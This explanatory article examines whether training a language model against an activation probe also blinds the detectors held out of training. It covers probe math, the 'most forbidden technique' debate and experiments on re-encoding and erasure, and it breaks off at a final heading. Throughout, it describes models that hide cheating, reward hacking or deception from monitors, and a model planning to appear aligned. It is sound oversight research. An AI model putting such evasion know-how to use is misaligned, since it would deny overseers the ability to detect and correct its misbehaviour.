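# Does training against one detector defeat the detectors kept out of training?

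## Detectors inside a model and checks kept out of training

The numbers a language model computes while producing an answer can carry information that doesn't appear in the text. An activation detector scores those numbers for an unwanted property, such as dishonesty or harmfulness. Developers mostly use such detectors to monitor finished models, but they can also train a model against one, changing the model to lower the detector's score. If the detector scores dishonesty, a lower score could mean that the model has become more honest, or that it lies as often as before and the detector no longer picks this up. To find out which has happened, developers keep other detectors out of training and apply them to the trained model. Researchers disagree about how reliable this check is.

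### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. An activation usually holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that Wehner and Fritz (2025) used in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, has more than twenty layers.

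A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and estimates whether some concept is present. The usual kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. If the score exceeds a threshold, often zero, the probe flags the text. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz fitted each of their toxicity probes on 500 responses, averaged the activations over all the tokens of a response, and chose layer 20 because the probe worked best there.

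Probes were first used to find out what information a model represents and at which layer. They have since become safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, partly because they reuse numbers the model has already computed and so need less computation than a second language model reading the full text.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a lie-detecting probe had w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of zero. Four responses might score as follows.

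| Response | Activation | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie A | (2, 1) | 2 | yes |
| Lie B | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | yes |
| Honest answer A | (1.5, 1) | 1 | yes |
| Honest answer B | (0.5, 1) | −1 | no |

The probe catches both lies and raises one false alarm. A higher threshold would remove the false alarm but miss lie B. Because these counts depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC instead. This is the chance that a random bad example scores above a random good one. The table gives four ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

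Now suppose training lowers the first number of every activation by 1.5. Every score drops by 3 and the probe flags nothing, but the AUROC is still 0.75 because the order of the responses has not changed. A developer who noticed could repair the monitor by lowering the threshold. This change is evasion, in which bad behaviour gets lower suspicion scores. If training had instead mixed the scores of lies and honest answers together, the AUROC would have fallen towards 0.5 and no threshold would have helped. That change is degradation, in which the detector separates bad from good less well. The two can occur together, but they require separate measurements.

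### Where a detector's score can enter training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computations. In gradient descent, developers define a loss, a single number that falls as the model does better. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, some procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The procedure can be anything that returns a number, such as a unit test, a human rating or another model.

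Either method can push a model so far from its starting point that it loses other abilities. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from a reference copy of itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, adjusted that coefficient during training to hold the divergence near 0.15, since a fixed coefficient lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

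A training detector is a detector whose score enters training as part of the loss, as part of the reward, or through preference labels.

Wehner and Fritz added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the ordinary language-modelling loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) used a loss of max(0, 1 + score) for each token, plus a KL penalty. In the example above, lie A would incur a loss of 3, while honest answer B, with a score of −1, would incur none. In both designs the score is attached, meaning that the gradient runs through the probe into the activations, so each training step contains direct information about how to change the activations to lower the score.

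A reward works less directly. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to judge whether a model had properly retracted or corrected a false claim, and used their scores to reward the model's attempts. The scores affected which responses became more likely, but no gradient passed through the probes. The resulting model, run with probes monitoring its output, hallucinated 58% less than the original. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place; the rest came from corrections made while the probes were running.

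In preference training, a detector influences the model indirectly, through the preference labels. Developers show the model pairs of responses and make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Wehner and Fritz generated five responses to each prompt, then used the one the probe scored lowest as the preferred response and the one it scored highest as the rejected response. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced a protocol in which a lie detector decides which responses go to an expensive, careful evaluator and which go to a cheap one that lies can fool. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the protocol to a model with 405 billion parameters and simulated both evaluators. Their detector affected training only by changing how often a lie was preferred to the truth, which was about 73% of the time for unflagged lies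 and about 12% for flagged ones.

### Why use internal signals, and why hold some back

Some properties are hard to judge from output. A lie and a sincere mistake can use the same words and differ only in what the speaker believes. Wehner and Fritz give honesty as their motivating example for this reason, although they ran their experiments on toxicity, which a text classifier detects well. Libon and colleagues consider a more adversarial case, in which a capable model produces whatever answers its training rewards without acquiring the intended behaviour. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), adds questions about motive, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

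Prasad and colleagues needed a large model with web search to check the factual claims in a long answer. Using probes to imitate that model's verdicts also cut the price per rewarded correction to roughly a ninetieth.

Prasad and colleagues note that if a probe predicts a concept across many contexts, this is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept. To show that the model also uses this information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A training signal built on a probe therefore relies on a correlation between the probe's output and the behaviour, and training may break that correlation instead of changing the behaviour. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it.

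The standard precaution is to hold some detectors out of training. Developers keep these detectors' scores out of the loss, the reward and the preference labels, and use them only to check the result. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it does not train against activation-based monitoring. It listed two exceptions to its wider rule against training on internal signals and reasoning. Filters on some training data had access to the model's written reasoning, and an error exposed that reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic treats its auditing and monitoring as a test set. When these find a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it, develop fixes against that evaluation, and take the training data for the fix from a third source.

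Nanda is less sure that the test set is worth much yet, and writes that he does not trust any existing lie detector. If he is right, training against probes mainly endangers a safeguard that developers hope to have in the future, rather than one they already rely on.

### Five levels of monitoring

A held-out detector is one that wasn't used in training, but it may resemble the detector that was, closely or hardly at all. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale for this resemblance, which starts with the probe used in training and changes more and more of it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods for training models through their internals, as do Prasad and colleagues.

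| Level | Detector applied after training | What stays fixed | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe, unchanged | Direction, probe family, layer, model | The old direction still separates the concept |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | Probe family, layer, model | The concept is still linearly readable at that layer, perhaps along a new direction |
| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | Layer, model | The layer still holds the information, perhaps in a form no linear probe can read |
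| 4 | Probe at another layer | Model | The information exists somewhere in the model |
| 5 | A different model, judging the input or output | Nothing | The text itself carries evidence of the concept |

Success at level 1 is the most convenient for a developer, who can keep using the existing monitor. Level 2 requires labelled examples, but not always new ones. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes by running the same labelled texts through the changed model. Level 3 covers concepts that no straight boundary can separate. If a concept were present whenever an activation's two numbers had the same sign, no choice of w and b would find it reliably, but a probe with a curved boundary could. Level 5 includes text monitors, which are language models that read another model's output or written reasoning and score it for misbehaviour. They can succeed whether or not the trained model's own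 activations are still readable.

Different probes of the same layer can give very different results. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds, and at one layer applied a technique that removes the linear trace of the background scenery. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two further layers. Anyone who had used only linear probes at that layer would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background. Fel and colleagues warn more generally that the failure of one detector does not establish that the information, or the behaviour, has gone.

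Some common checks don't fit neatly on the scale. Wehner and Fritz tested their trained models with held-out probes that they had fitted beforehand on separate data. These probes don't belong at level 1, because their directions differ from the training probe's, or at level 2, because nobody refitted them to the trained model. A check's level also depends on which model supplies the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored their trained models' responses with the original lie detector, but computed the activations with the original model. Although the probe's weights were unchanged, this check belongs at level 5 because a separate model processed the text.

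A claim that an "unseen detector" still works, or has stopped working, can therefore mean any of five things. Distance on the scale also doesn't determine how much one detector's failure implies about another's. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a post from the research group Aether, points out that two detectors may degrade together when training targets one of them, or may have had the same blind spots from the start.

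The argument against relying on held-out detectors starts from a common warning, described in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. On this argument, training does so by changing the representations that all detectors rely on, so the detectors kept out of training must eventually fail too. One reply is that a model cannot fully hide computation that its behaviour needs. Another is that detectors that work in different ways fail independently, so the others may still work after one fails.

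## The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on held-out detectors comes from a few short warnings, mostly in essays and forum posts. The writers agree that training against a detector is dangerous, but they leave out some of the steps between that detector failing and all the others failing.

### Where the warning comes from

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 27 concerns detectors of "unaligned thoughts", meaning internal processes that aim at something the developers don't want. Yudkowsky writes that optimizing against such a detector produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, but he doesn't estimate the proportions. He then adds: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against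 interpretability." This extends the claim from one detector to every method of reading a model's internals, and he gives no mechanism for that in this item.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher later at Anthropic, described the same problem in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which calls a tool robust to training if it keeps giving correct answers even when developers train directly on its output. Suppose the tools show that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a loss term that favours the opposite reading. If the model then looks indifferent to gold coins, it really is indifferent if the tools are robust to training, but it may care as much as before if they are not.

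In 2022 Hubinger called progress towards such tools "essentially nonexistent". He thought the best approach was to understand each change that gradient descent makes to a model as it happens, so that developers could tell whether the change had made the model more transparent or had only exploited a flaw in the tool. He also thought that the goal was achievable, and expected alignment to be achievable too once robust tools could check an entire model. In his view, then, a detector that fails under training is a poor detector, and better ones might not fail.

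The warning got its popular name in March 2025 from *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can lead it to hide them while it continues to misbehave. Mowshowitz uses X for a model's final output, M for the method it uses to produce X, and T for the technique developers use to analyse M. His general rule is that developers should train only on X, because they rely on T to detect misbehaviour and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

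For Mowshowitz, any use of a monitor's findings that later influences a model counts as pressure, even if the score never enters a reward. He thinks a monitor that changes during training would have essentially the same effect as a fixed one.

Read literally, his reason covers only T and doesn't explain why a developer who trains on one technique would also lose another. A comment in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* comes closer to explaining this with the idea that the pressure moves into the parts of a model that developers don't know about or don't fully understand. If so, a held-out detector built on what developers do understand would miss the behaviour too.

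### Four premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Training lowers the training detector's score.
2. Hiding misbehaviour is easier to learn than behaving well.
3. The change that hides misbehaviour from the training detector carries over to detectors that developers never used in training.
4. With enough optimization pressure, the carry-over is complete.

Few people dispute that training can lower the score, since developers add the detector for that purpose. But success makes the score less informative. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) explains, after training against a measure one expects a good result on it from aligned and misaligned models alike. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

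Premise 2 is that training lowers the score mostly by making the model's thoughts harder to detect and only a little by making them better aligned, a distinction taken from Yudkowsky. If training instead makes the model behave well, there is no misbehaviour for a held-out detector to miss.

The claim that training against one detector also defeats detectors kept out of training needs its own argument, as a thought experiment in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* helps to show. During human evolution, a robot measures anger by watching the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger. Whenever the population exceeds a million, the robot removes the angrier half. Eventually anger evolves to arise in a region the robot doesn't watch, and people are as angry as they were at the start. This plausibly explains why the robot's measurement fails, but a second observer who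 scanned the whole brain could still find the anger, because the robot never selected against that scan. The second observer would fail only if the two instruments depended on something in common. For language models, the proposed common factor is the set of internal representations that different detectors read.

A commenter on Neel Nanda's February 2026 post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguished several possible results of adding a probe to the loss. The model might keep its representations and behave as intended, in which case premise 2 is false. It might change them in a way that defeats the original probe but not a refitted one, so the carry-over is limited. Or it might change them so that refitting no longer helps, for example by replacing a linear encoding with a nonlinear one, and only this result would defeat every linear probe at a layer.

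The amount of carry-over may also depend on how the score enters training. Another commenter on Nanda's post guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse than sending gradients through a probe, because the gradients would most likely disable only that probe, while a model trained by reward would learn something that generalizes to more probes. Others were less worried. One reply pointed out that many reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, are in effect linear probes on a model's final layer, and that their use had done no obvious harm to interpretability. None of the participants offered a measurement, and Nanda says he doesn't know what effect removing the gradient would have.

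Premise 4 is the hardest to support from these texts. Item 27 and *The Most Forbidden Technique* give reasons to expect the training detector to fail, but no reason to expect the damage to other detectors to grow until they stop working too. There is also reason to expect that damage to level off, because the penalty acts only on the training detector's score. In the loss that Libon and colleagues used, for example, both the loss and its gradient are zero for any token that scores −1 or less. Once every token scores at or below −1, the penalty no longer changes the model, regardless of what the other detectors can still detect. Refitting the probe during training would make the penalty active again each time, and Nanda worries about that design more than about a fixed probe.

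### Three strengths of conclusion

People who warn that held-out detectors will fail can mean very different things by it.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out detectors get somewhat worse | Premise 1, some hiding, and some carry-over | Held-out detectors that separate good from bad behaviour as well as before |
| All detectors of the same family fail | Premises 1 and 2, with complete carry-over inside the family | One detector of that family that still works |
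| Every possible detector fails | All four premises, with complete carry-over to detectors of every kind | One working detector of any kind |

Each conclusion also calls for a different response. If held-out detectors get somewhat worse, developers can measure the loss and allow for it. If a whole family fails, such as every linear probe at one layer, they need to hold back a detector of another kind. Every possible detector would have to fail before training against one left developers with no way to check the result.

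That last conclusion, that no detector could find the misbehaviour, is very hard to establish because it covers detectors that nobody has built. Hubinger distinguishes between understanding a chosen part of a model and establishing whether something exists anywhere in it. The failure of a few probes is evidence about the places those probes read, but the conclusion requires knowledge of the whole model. Hubinger's definition also leaves room for detectors that still work after a model is trained directly against them, and if such a detector is possible, the conclusion is false.

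Developers can still be in difficulty without it. Hubinger imagines that they discover deception by luck and change the training process to remove it. If the signs then disappear, he writes, they have no reason to believe the deception is gone rather than undetectable. This worry assumes only that deception can be hidden and that the developers have no other check they can trust.

All four premises describe what training does to a model, but a model could also evade detection on purpose. Hubinger calls a model "deceptive" if it understands its training well enough to appear aligned deliberately, and he considers such a model harder to guard against than gradient descent. Gradient descent has more direct access to the model's internals and usually more computing power, but it works by simple local steps, while a deceptive model could plan. Keeping a detector out of training gives less protection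 against a deceptive model, since the model might anticipate a kind of test that never influenced its training.

### Is hiding the easier path?

Nanda's post contains the main reply to premise 2. He argues that gradient descent generally arrives at solutions that are easy to reach from where the model started. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to withstand every way of fooling it that training might find. But if the model can also do well through good behaviour, the detector only has to be harder to fool than good behaviour is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

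He says his earlier work on a method called CAFT suggests that this "seems to somewhat work". CAFT removes unwanted concept directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning. The support is indirect, because removing a direction differs from penalizing a detector's score.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* illustrates the same idea with a diagram in which every possible behaviour is a point and each detector passes the points in some region. Simply penalizing a model may move it to the nearest point inside that region. The result then depends on whether good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour is nearer.

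Mowshowitz agrees with Nanda that fooling a monitor is harder for training to find than not trying to fool it. He writes that with a little pressure the model stops misbehaving, and with a lot more it learns to misbehave undetected, because that is the "optimal" solution. So the best-known advocate of the ban doesn't hold premise 2 as stated.

An example with invented numbers shows when that happens. Suppose a model earns 10 points for cheating on a coding task and 7 for honest work, and a detector deducts 6 points for open cheating. Hiding takes effort that lowers the value of cheating by 2 points. Open cheating is then worth 4 points, honest work 7 and perfectly hidden cheating 8. The model might learn to work honestly first and keep doing so for a long time, but hidden cheating would still be worth one more point. If hiding lowered the value of cheating by 4 points instead of 2, hidden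 cheating would be worth only 6, and longer training would not favor a switch away from honest work.

Raising the deduction from 6 to 60 doesn't change the comparison between honest work and perfectly hidden cheating, which the detector never penalizes. But hiding is often imperfect. If hidden cheating still incurs a tenth of the deduction, its value is 7.4 under the smaller penalty and only 2 under the larger one. "Enough pressure" can therefore mean longer training, which gives the model more chances to find a way of hiding, or a stronger penalty, which can remove the advantage of imperfect hiding.

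Nanda's reply is therefore most convincing where good behaviour earns about as much as bad, and weaker where the task rewards cheating. He expects training on internals to be most useful for influencing how a model generalizes, including to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task. But he also thinks using it against reward hacking might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general.

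He also objects to treating internals as a special case. All training optimizes a stand-in for what developers want, he argues, and developers already train on behaviour, which can also look better than it is. One response is to extend the prohibition to detectors of bad output. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that training against these is also a mistake, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

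### The burden of proof

Nanda's post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces a comment by Bronson Schoen that gives a reason to treat a model's internals differently. If developers train on the model's behaviour, they can still examine its written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and bad behaviour disappears, an obvious possibility is that the activations now conceal it. The developers can then no longer rely on the evidence closest to the cause of the behaviour.

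Schoen also objects to how AI companies handle the uncertainty, expecting them to use any sufficiently useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes hiding. Schoen calls this an inverted burden of proof and thinks those who want to train on internals should have to show that a reliable held-out detector remains. Schoen particularly fears that a technique will seem to solve reward hacking and go into use without such a detector.

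Nanda replied that "held out detector" covers many tools. Nonlinear probes might work after linear ones fail, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, might work even if all probes fail. Probes for other concepts could also be unaffected. He thinks outsiders could easily show that a method causes hiding, but he wants critics to also show either that the technique failed at its job and only broke the evaluations, or that the tool it broke was useful and important.

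Nanda's list of detectors that might survive is a good answer to the claim that every detector must fail, but it is a poor reason to trust any particular one, since he says only that each "might" work. His case is strongest for researching these methods, and he writes that he doesn't know whether using them on the most advanced models would be beneficial. For that use, Schoen has the stronger argument, because a developer who relies on a held-out detector needs evidence about that detector.

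### From a ban to conditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who welcomed the company's 2025 warning, proposes a different rule from Mowshowitz's. He says developers must keep some test of alignment out of training and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. This rule allows them to train on internals as long as they keep a sufficiently different test out of training.

It is hard to decide which detectors count as similar. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats similarity as how strongly a detector's failures correlate with those of the detectors used in training. A second linear probe at the same layer may be held out and still be too similar to pass Kokotajlo's test. To apply his rule, developers need to know which detectors fail together, and they can learn that only by training against some and measuring others.

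Further posts in July 2026 argued that the danger of training on internals depends on the circumstances. One proposal, similar to Kokotajlo's, would let developers train on any measure if they keep measures uncorrelated with it for validation. Another ties the risk to the behaviour being penalised. The risk is greater if the relevant features can be disguised without disrupting the model's computation, and if the rest of training strongly rewards the behaviour. Avoiding shutdown is an example, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Penalising it with a linear probe would probably not be a robust remedy. Developers would therefore need to explain why the features they read are harder to change than the misbehaviour is to remove, and the proponent of this condition expected that almost none could.

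*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* argues that the danger depends on the order of training. If the robot in its thought experiment had selected against anger only once and evolution had then stopped, people really would have been less angry. By analogy, developers could train against a detector at the end, as long as they did no capability training (training to perform tasks better) afterwards. Further capability training would produce new misbehaviour, and repeated rounds of training would favour whatever the detector missed. The post therefore objects to current practice, in which companies often train a model to be honest and harmless first and then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance.

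One weakness of the analogy is that a single cull chooses among people who already exist, whereas training against a detector makes many small changes, each responding to the score left after the previous one. Hiding could therefore develop during this training even if no capability training followed. The post's other proposal, to evaluate a saved earlier version of the model, avoids this problem because that version was never trained against the detector, but it provides only indirect evidence about the new version. The post assumes that the new version is unlikely to have worse intentions than the old one, but accepts that its intentions will be better hidden.

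## What happens to a concept when its probe is penalised

Premise 3 is that a change which hides misbehaviour from the training detector also hides it from other detectors. Whether it does depends on what happens to the information that the training detector can no longer read. Fel and colleagues worked this out with exact equations for small networks, then looked for the same changes in larger models. In the simplest network, if using the concept still helps with the task, training immediately starts to rebuild it along a new direction, where a newly fitted linear probe can find it. Under other conditions the concept ends up in a form that only nonlinear probes can read, or disappears from the layer.

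### A network with one unwanted feature

The network's input x has two parts: core features x_c, which developers want it to use, and one feature x_u, which they don't. Both help to predict the target y. In a classifier of bird photographs, the core features might describe the bird and x_u the scenery behind it. The network computes

z = Wx

h = Pz

ŷ = w·h

The encoder W is a matrix with one column for each input feature, and the column W_u determines how x_u enters the activation z. The projection P deletes one direction a, scaled to length one, along which the encoder originally represented x_u:

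Pz = z − (a·z)a

The head w is a list of weights that turns what remains into a prediction ŷ. These weights belong to the model, not to a probe.

The projection stands in for a very strong penalty on the activation's component along the direction a. Increasing the penalty pushes that component towards zero, and the projection sets it to exactly zero. Real penalties are weaker, so a model can keep a higher detector score if that improves its performance on the task.

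The analysis starts from a network that has already learned to use x_u. Fel and colleagues then insert the projection, hold it fixed and continue training. They monitor h instead of z, because z still contains x_u along the old direction but the rest of the network receives only h. They also assume that x_u starts with its own hidden direction. A two-layer linear network trained from very small weights would represent all its features along a single direction, so no projection could remove x_u alone.

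### Where the gradient goes

Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example, and let E[·] denote an average over examples. The loss is E[½δ²]. The prediction is ŷ = w·(PWx), which equals (Pw)·(Wx) because P is symmetric.

Consider the entry of W in row i and column j, which multiplies the input x_j and adds the result to the i-th number of z. Raising it by a tiny amount ε raises the prediction by ε(Pw)ᵢxⱼ, and so changes the loss by ε(Pw)ᵢE[δxⱼ]. Gradient descent therefore changes the entry in proportion to −(Pw)ᵢE[δxⱼ]. The same reasoning applied to w gives the second line of what the paper calls Proposition 1 (leaving out the step size):

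change in W = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

change in w = −PW E[δx]

For the unwanted feature's column, the first line becomes

change in W_u = −(Pw) E[δx_u]

P deletes the direction a, so the vector Pw has no component along a, and neither does any change to W or w. The old encoding of x_u therefore receives no gradient and stays in z unchanged, but it no longer affects the output.

Meanwhile a new encoding grows along Pw, the direction through which the head already uses the core features. Its speed depends on E[δx_u], which measures how far the error still varies with x_u, and so how much the task loss could still gain from that feature. In a fully trained network this average is zero. The projection changes that by removing the term β_u x_u from the prediction, where β_u is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of y. If x_u has a variance of one and is independent of the core features,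 and the network still fits those features exactly, then E[δx_u] = −β_u and

change in W_u = β_u Pw

The right-hand side doesn't contain W_u, so the new encoding starts growing at full speed on the first step, even after a perfect removal. If its growth were proportional to its size, it would start from almost nothing and take a long time to matter. An imperfect removal leaves some of the feature behind, which changes the starting point but hardly affects the speed.

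### Three steps with numbers

Suppose there is a single core feature, x_c, and the target is y = x_c + 2x_u, where x_c and x_u are independent with mean zero and variance one. The trained network stores x_c in the first number of z and x_u in the second, and its head is w = (1, 2). The projection sets the second number to zero.

The prediction is now x_c alone, so the error is δ = −2x_u. This gives E[δx_c] = 0, E[δx_u] = −2 and Pw = (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes W_u from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1) and leaves w alone. Recomputing the error after each step gives these results:

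| Steps after projection | W_u | Model's coefficient on x_u | Correlation between x_u and the first number of h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.20, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| 2 | (0.38, 1) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| 3 | (0.55, 1) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

The original probe reads x_u from the second number of h and gets zero every time. A refitted linear probe would read the first number and detect the feature with growing accuracy. If the target had been x_c + 0.2x_u, the first step would have restored a coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The coefficient would not have returned if the target did not depend on x_u.

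In the example, removing the feature a second time by deleting the first number of h would also delete the core feature, because that number now mixes x_c with x_u. Networks with more hidden directions can partly separate the two again over a long run, because the head keeps changing. The amount of overlap varies in practice. In a language model that Fel and colleagues trained with a penalty on sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken objections), the sycophancy direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the direction that the main training objective favoured.

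The length of training also matters, especially when the core features partly predict the unwanted one. The network can then quickly recover some of its lost performance by using the core features more, while its reliance on x_u returns more slowly. In a simplified calculation with a correlation of 0.95, a run stopped between the fast and slow phases has recovered about 98% of the lost performance but only 53% of its former reliance on x_u. With uncorrelated features, the same recovery in performance brings back 86% of that reliance. In both cases, a run that continues to convergence returns to its original reliance on x_u.

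### Networks with many layers

Language models are residual networks. Each block of such a network adds its output to a running activation instead of replacing it:

rⁱ = rⁱ⁻¹ + fᵢ(rⁱ⁻¹)

Suppose the projection acts after block j, and let F stand for everything that comes later, so that ŷ = F(Prʲ). Proposition 2 gives the change in the parameters θᵢ of any block up to and including block j:

change in θᵢ = −E[δ (∂fᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ (∂rʲ/∂rⁱ)ᵀ P∇F]

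The last term, P∇F, has the same role as Pw did before. It contains the directions that later layers already use, minus the deleted one. The middle term describes how a change in the activation after block i affects the activation at the projection. Since every block adds to what came before, this term always includes a path that carries the signal down unchanged. Every block below the projection, even one many layers away from the probe, therefore receives a direct training signal to rebuild the unwanted feature.

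The old encoding is also less isolated than in the two-layer network. Only the final linear map of block j keeps its component along the deleted direction exactly fixed. Earlier blocks can still change what they write in that direction, and blocks after the projection can write the feature back into it, because the projection acts at only one point. A probe at another layer (level 4 on the monitoring scale) may therefore detect a concept that no probe at the penalised layer can detect.

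A layer-swapping test on the sycophancy model gives limited support for this picture. Fel and colleagues took a version trained without the penalty and replaced some of its blocks with those from the penalised version. Swapping five consecutive blocks that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, while swapping single blocks above that layer reproduced none of it. The penalty therefore acted mainly through the blocks just below the probe, but the test doesn't establish the proposition's claim that those blocks rebuild a deleted concept.

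### Re-encoding, nonlinear encoding and erasure

The original probe can lose a concept in three ways, and each leaves a different set of detectors working.

| Outcome | What has changed at the layer | What can still read the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | The concept has moved to a direction that the original probe does not read | A refitted linear probe (level 2) |
| Nonlinear encoding | The concept is present, but no linear probe can read it | A refitted nonlinear probe (level 3), or a linear probe at a later layer that has made it linear again (level 4) |
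| Erasure | The layer no longer represents the concept | Nothing at that layer; possibly a probe at another layer (level 4) or a separate model reading the text (level 5) |

Proposition 1 predicts only re-encoding, because a linear network has no other way to use the feature again. Fel and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. A model might spread a concept over several layers or tokens, or encode it in more complicated combinations of its activations, and each would probably need its own kind of detector.

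The original probe can also stop working when none of the three has happened. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, activations shifted across a frozen probe's boundary, but a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept. If every activation shifts by the same amount, the model has evaded the frozen probe without re-encoding the concept.

Encodings also drift as a model continues to train. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required paired activations from before and after the drift, but no labels. A rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Because drift alone can break a probe,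 researchers need a comparison run without the penalty to tell whether the penalty caused an original probe to fail.

### The background concept in Waterbirds

The experiment with land and water birds includes such a comparison. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenery. Fel and colleagues trained on 2,066 birds, with every land bird on land and every water bird on water, so a model could classify them all from the scenery alone. They tested on other birds, each shown against both backgrounds. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, reached 51.6% with ordinary training.

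The background direction is the average activation for 64 birds placed on water minus the average for the same birds placed on land. Training then penalised the model for relying on this direction, that is, for changing its classification when the activation moved along it. Penalising a probe's score targets the concept's presence rather than the model's reliance on it, but both penalties constrain a chosen direction and leave the model free to use others.

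The background direction barely moved during training without a penalty. When the penalty was fixed on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background concept moved away from that direction. The penalty reduced the model's reliance on the old encoding while the encoder learned another one elsewhere, as Proposition 1 predicts.

Recomputing the direction at intervals keeps the penalty aimed at the concept as its encoding changes. When Fel and colleagues did this every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. When they refreshed every 5,000 steps, the model came to rely on the background again between refreshes, and accuracy fell temporarily after each one. The direction has to be recomputed before the model can re-encode the concept, and the speed of re-encoding depends on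 the learning rate and on how much the penalty reduces task performance. Each refresh also blocks the newest encoding, which creates new pressure to form another.

The higher accuracy may have come with weaker monitoring. The penalty in the refresh experiment multiplies two quantities: how sensitive the classification is to the background direction, and how far the activation lies along that direction. A model can lower the product by ceasing to use the background or by ceasing to represent it, which is called erasure. Regular refreshes produced erasure, with the average activations for land and water scenes merging within each class of bird. In one set of DINOv2 runs, the AUROC of refitted linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and that of the original direction fell nearly to chance. Erasure was only partial in those runs, but a nonlinear probe recovered almost nothing that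 a linear one had missed.

The same penalty had a different effect on ResNet-50, an older image network, where linear probes could read the background throughout training. In DINOv2, a penalty on the classification's sensitivity alone kept the original direction's AUROC near 1.0, because it put little pressure on the encoder to remove the background. Blocking the part of the gradient that rewards lower activation also protected the original probe. As Fel and colleagues let more of that gradient through, readability held steady at first and then dropped abruptly. When the penalty was stronger, the drop came with less of the gradient let through. The effect on the original probe therefore depended on the architecture and on the penalty's form and strength.

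### Refitting often enough to block re-encoding

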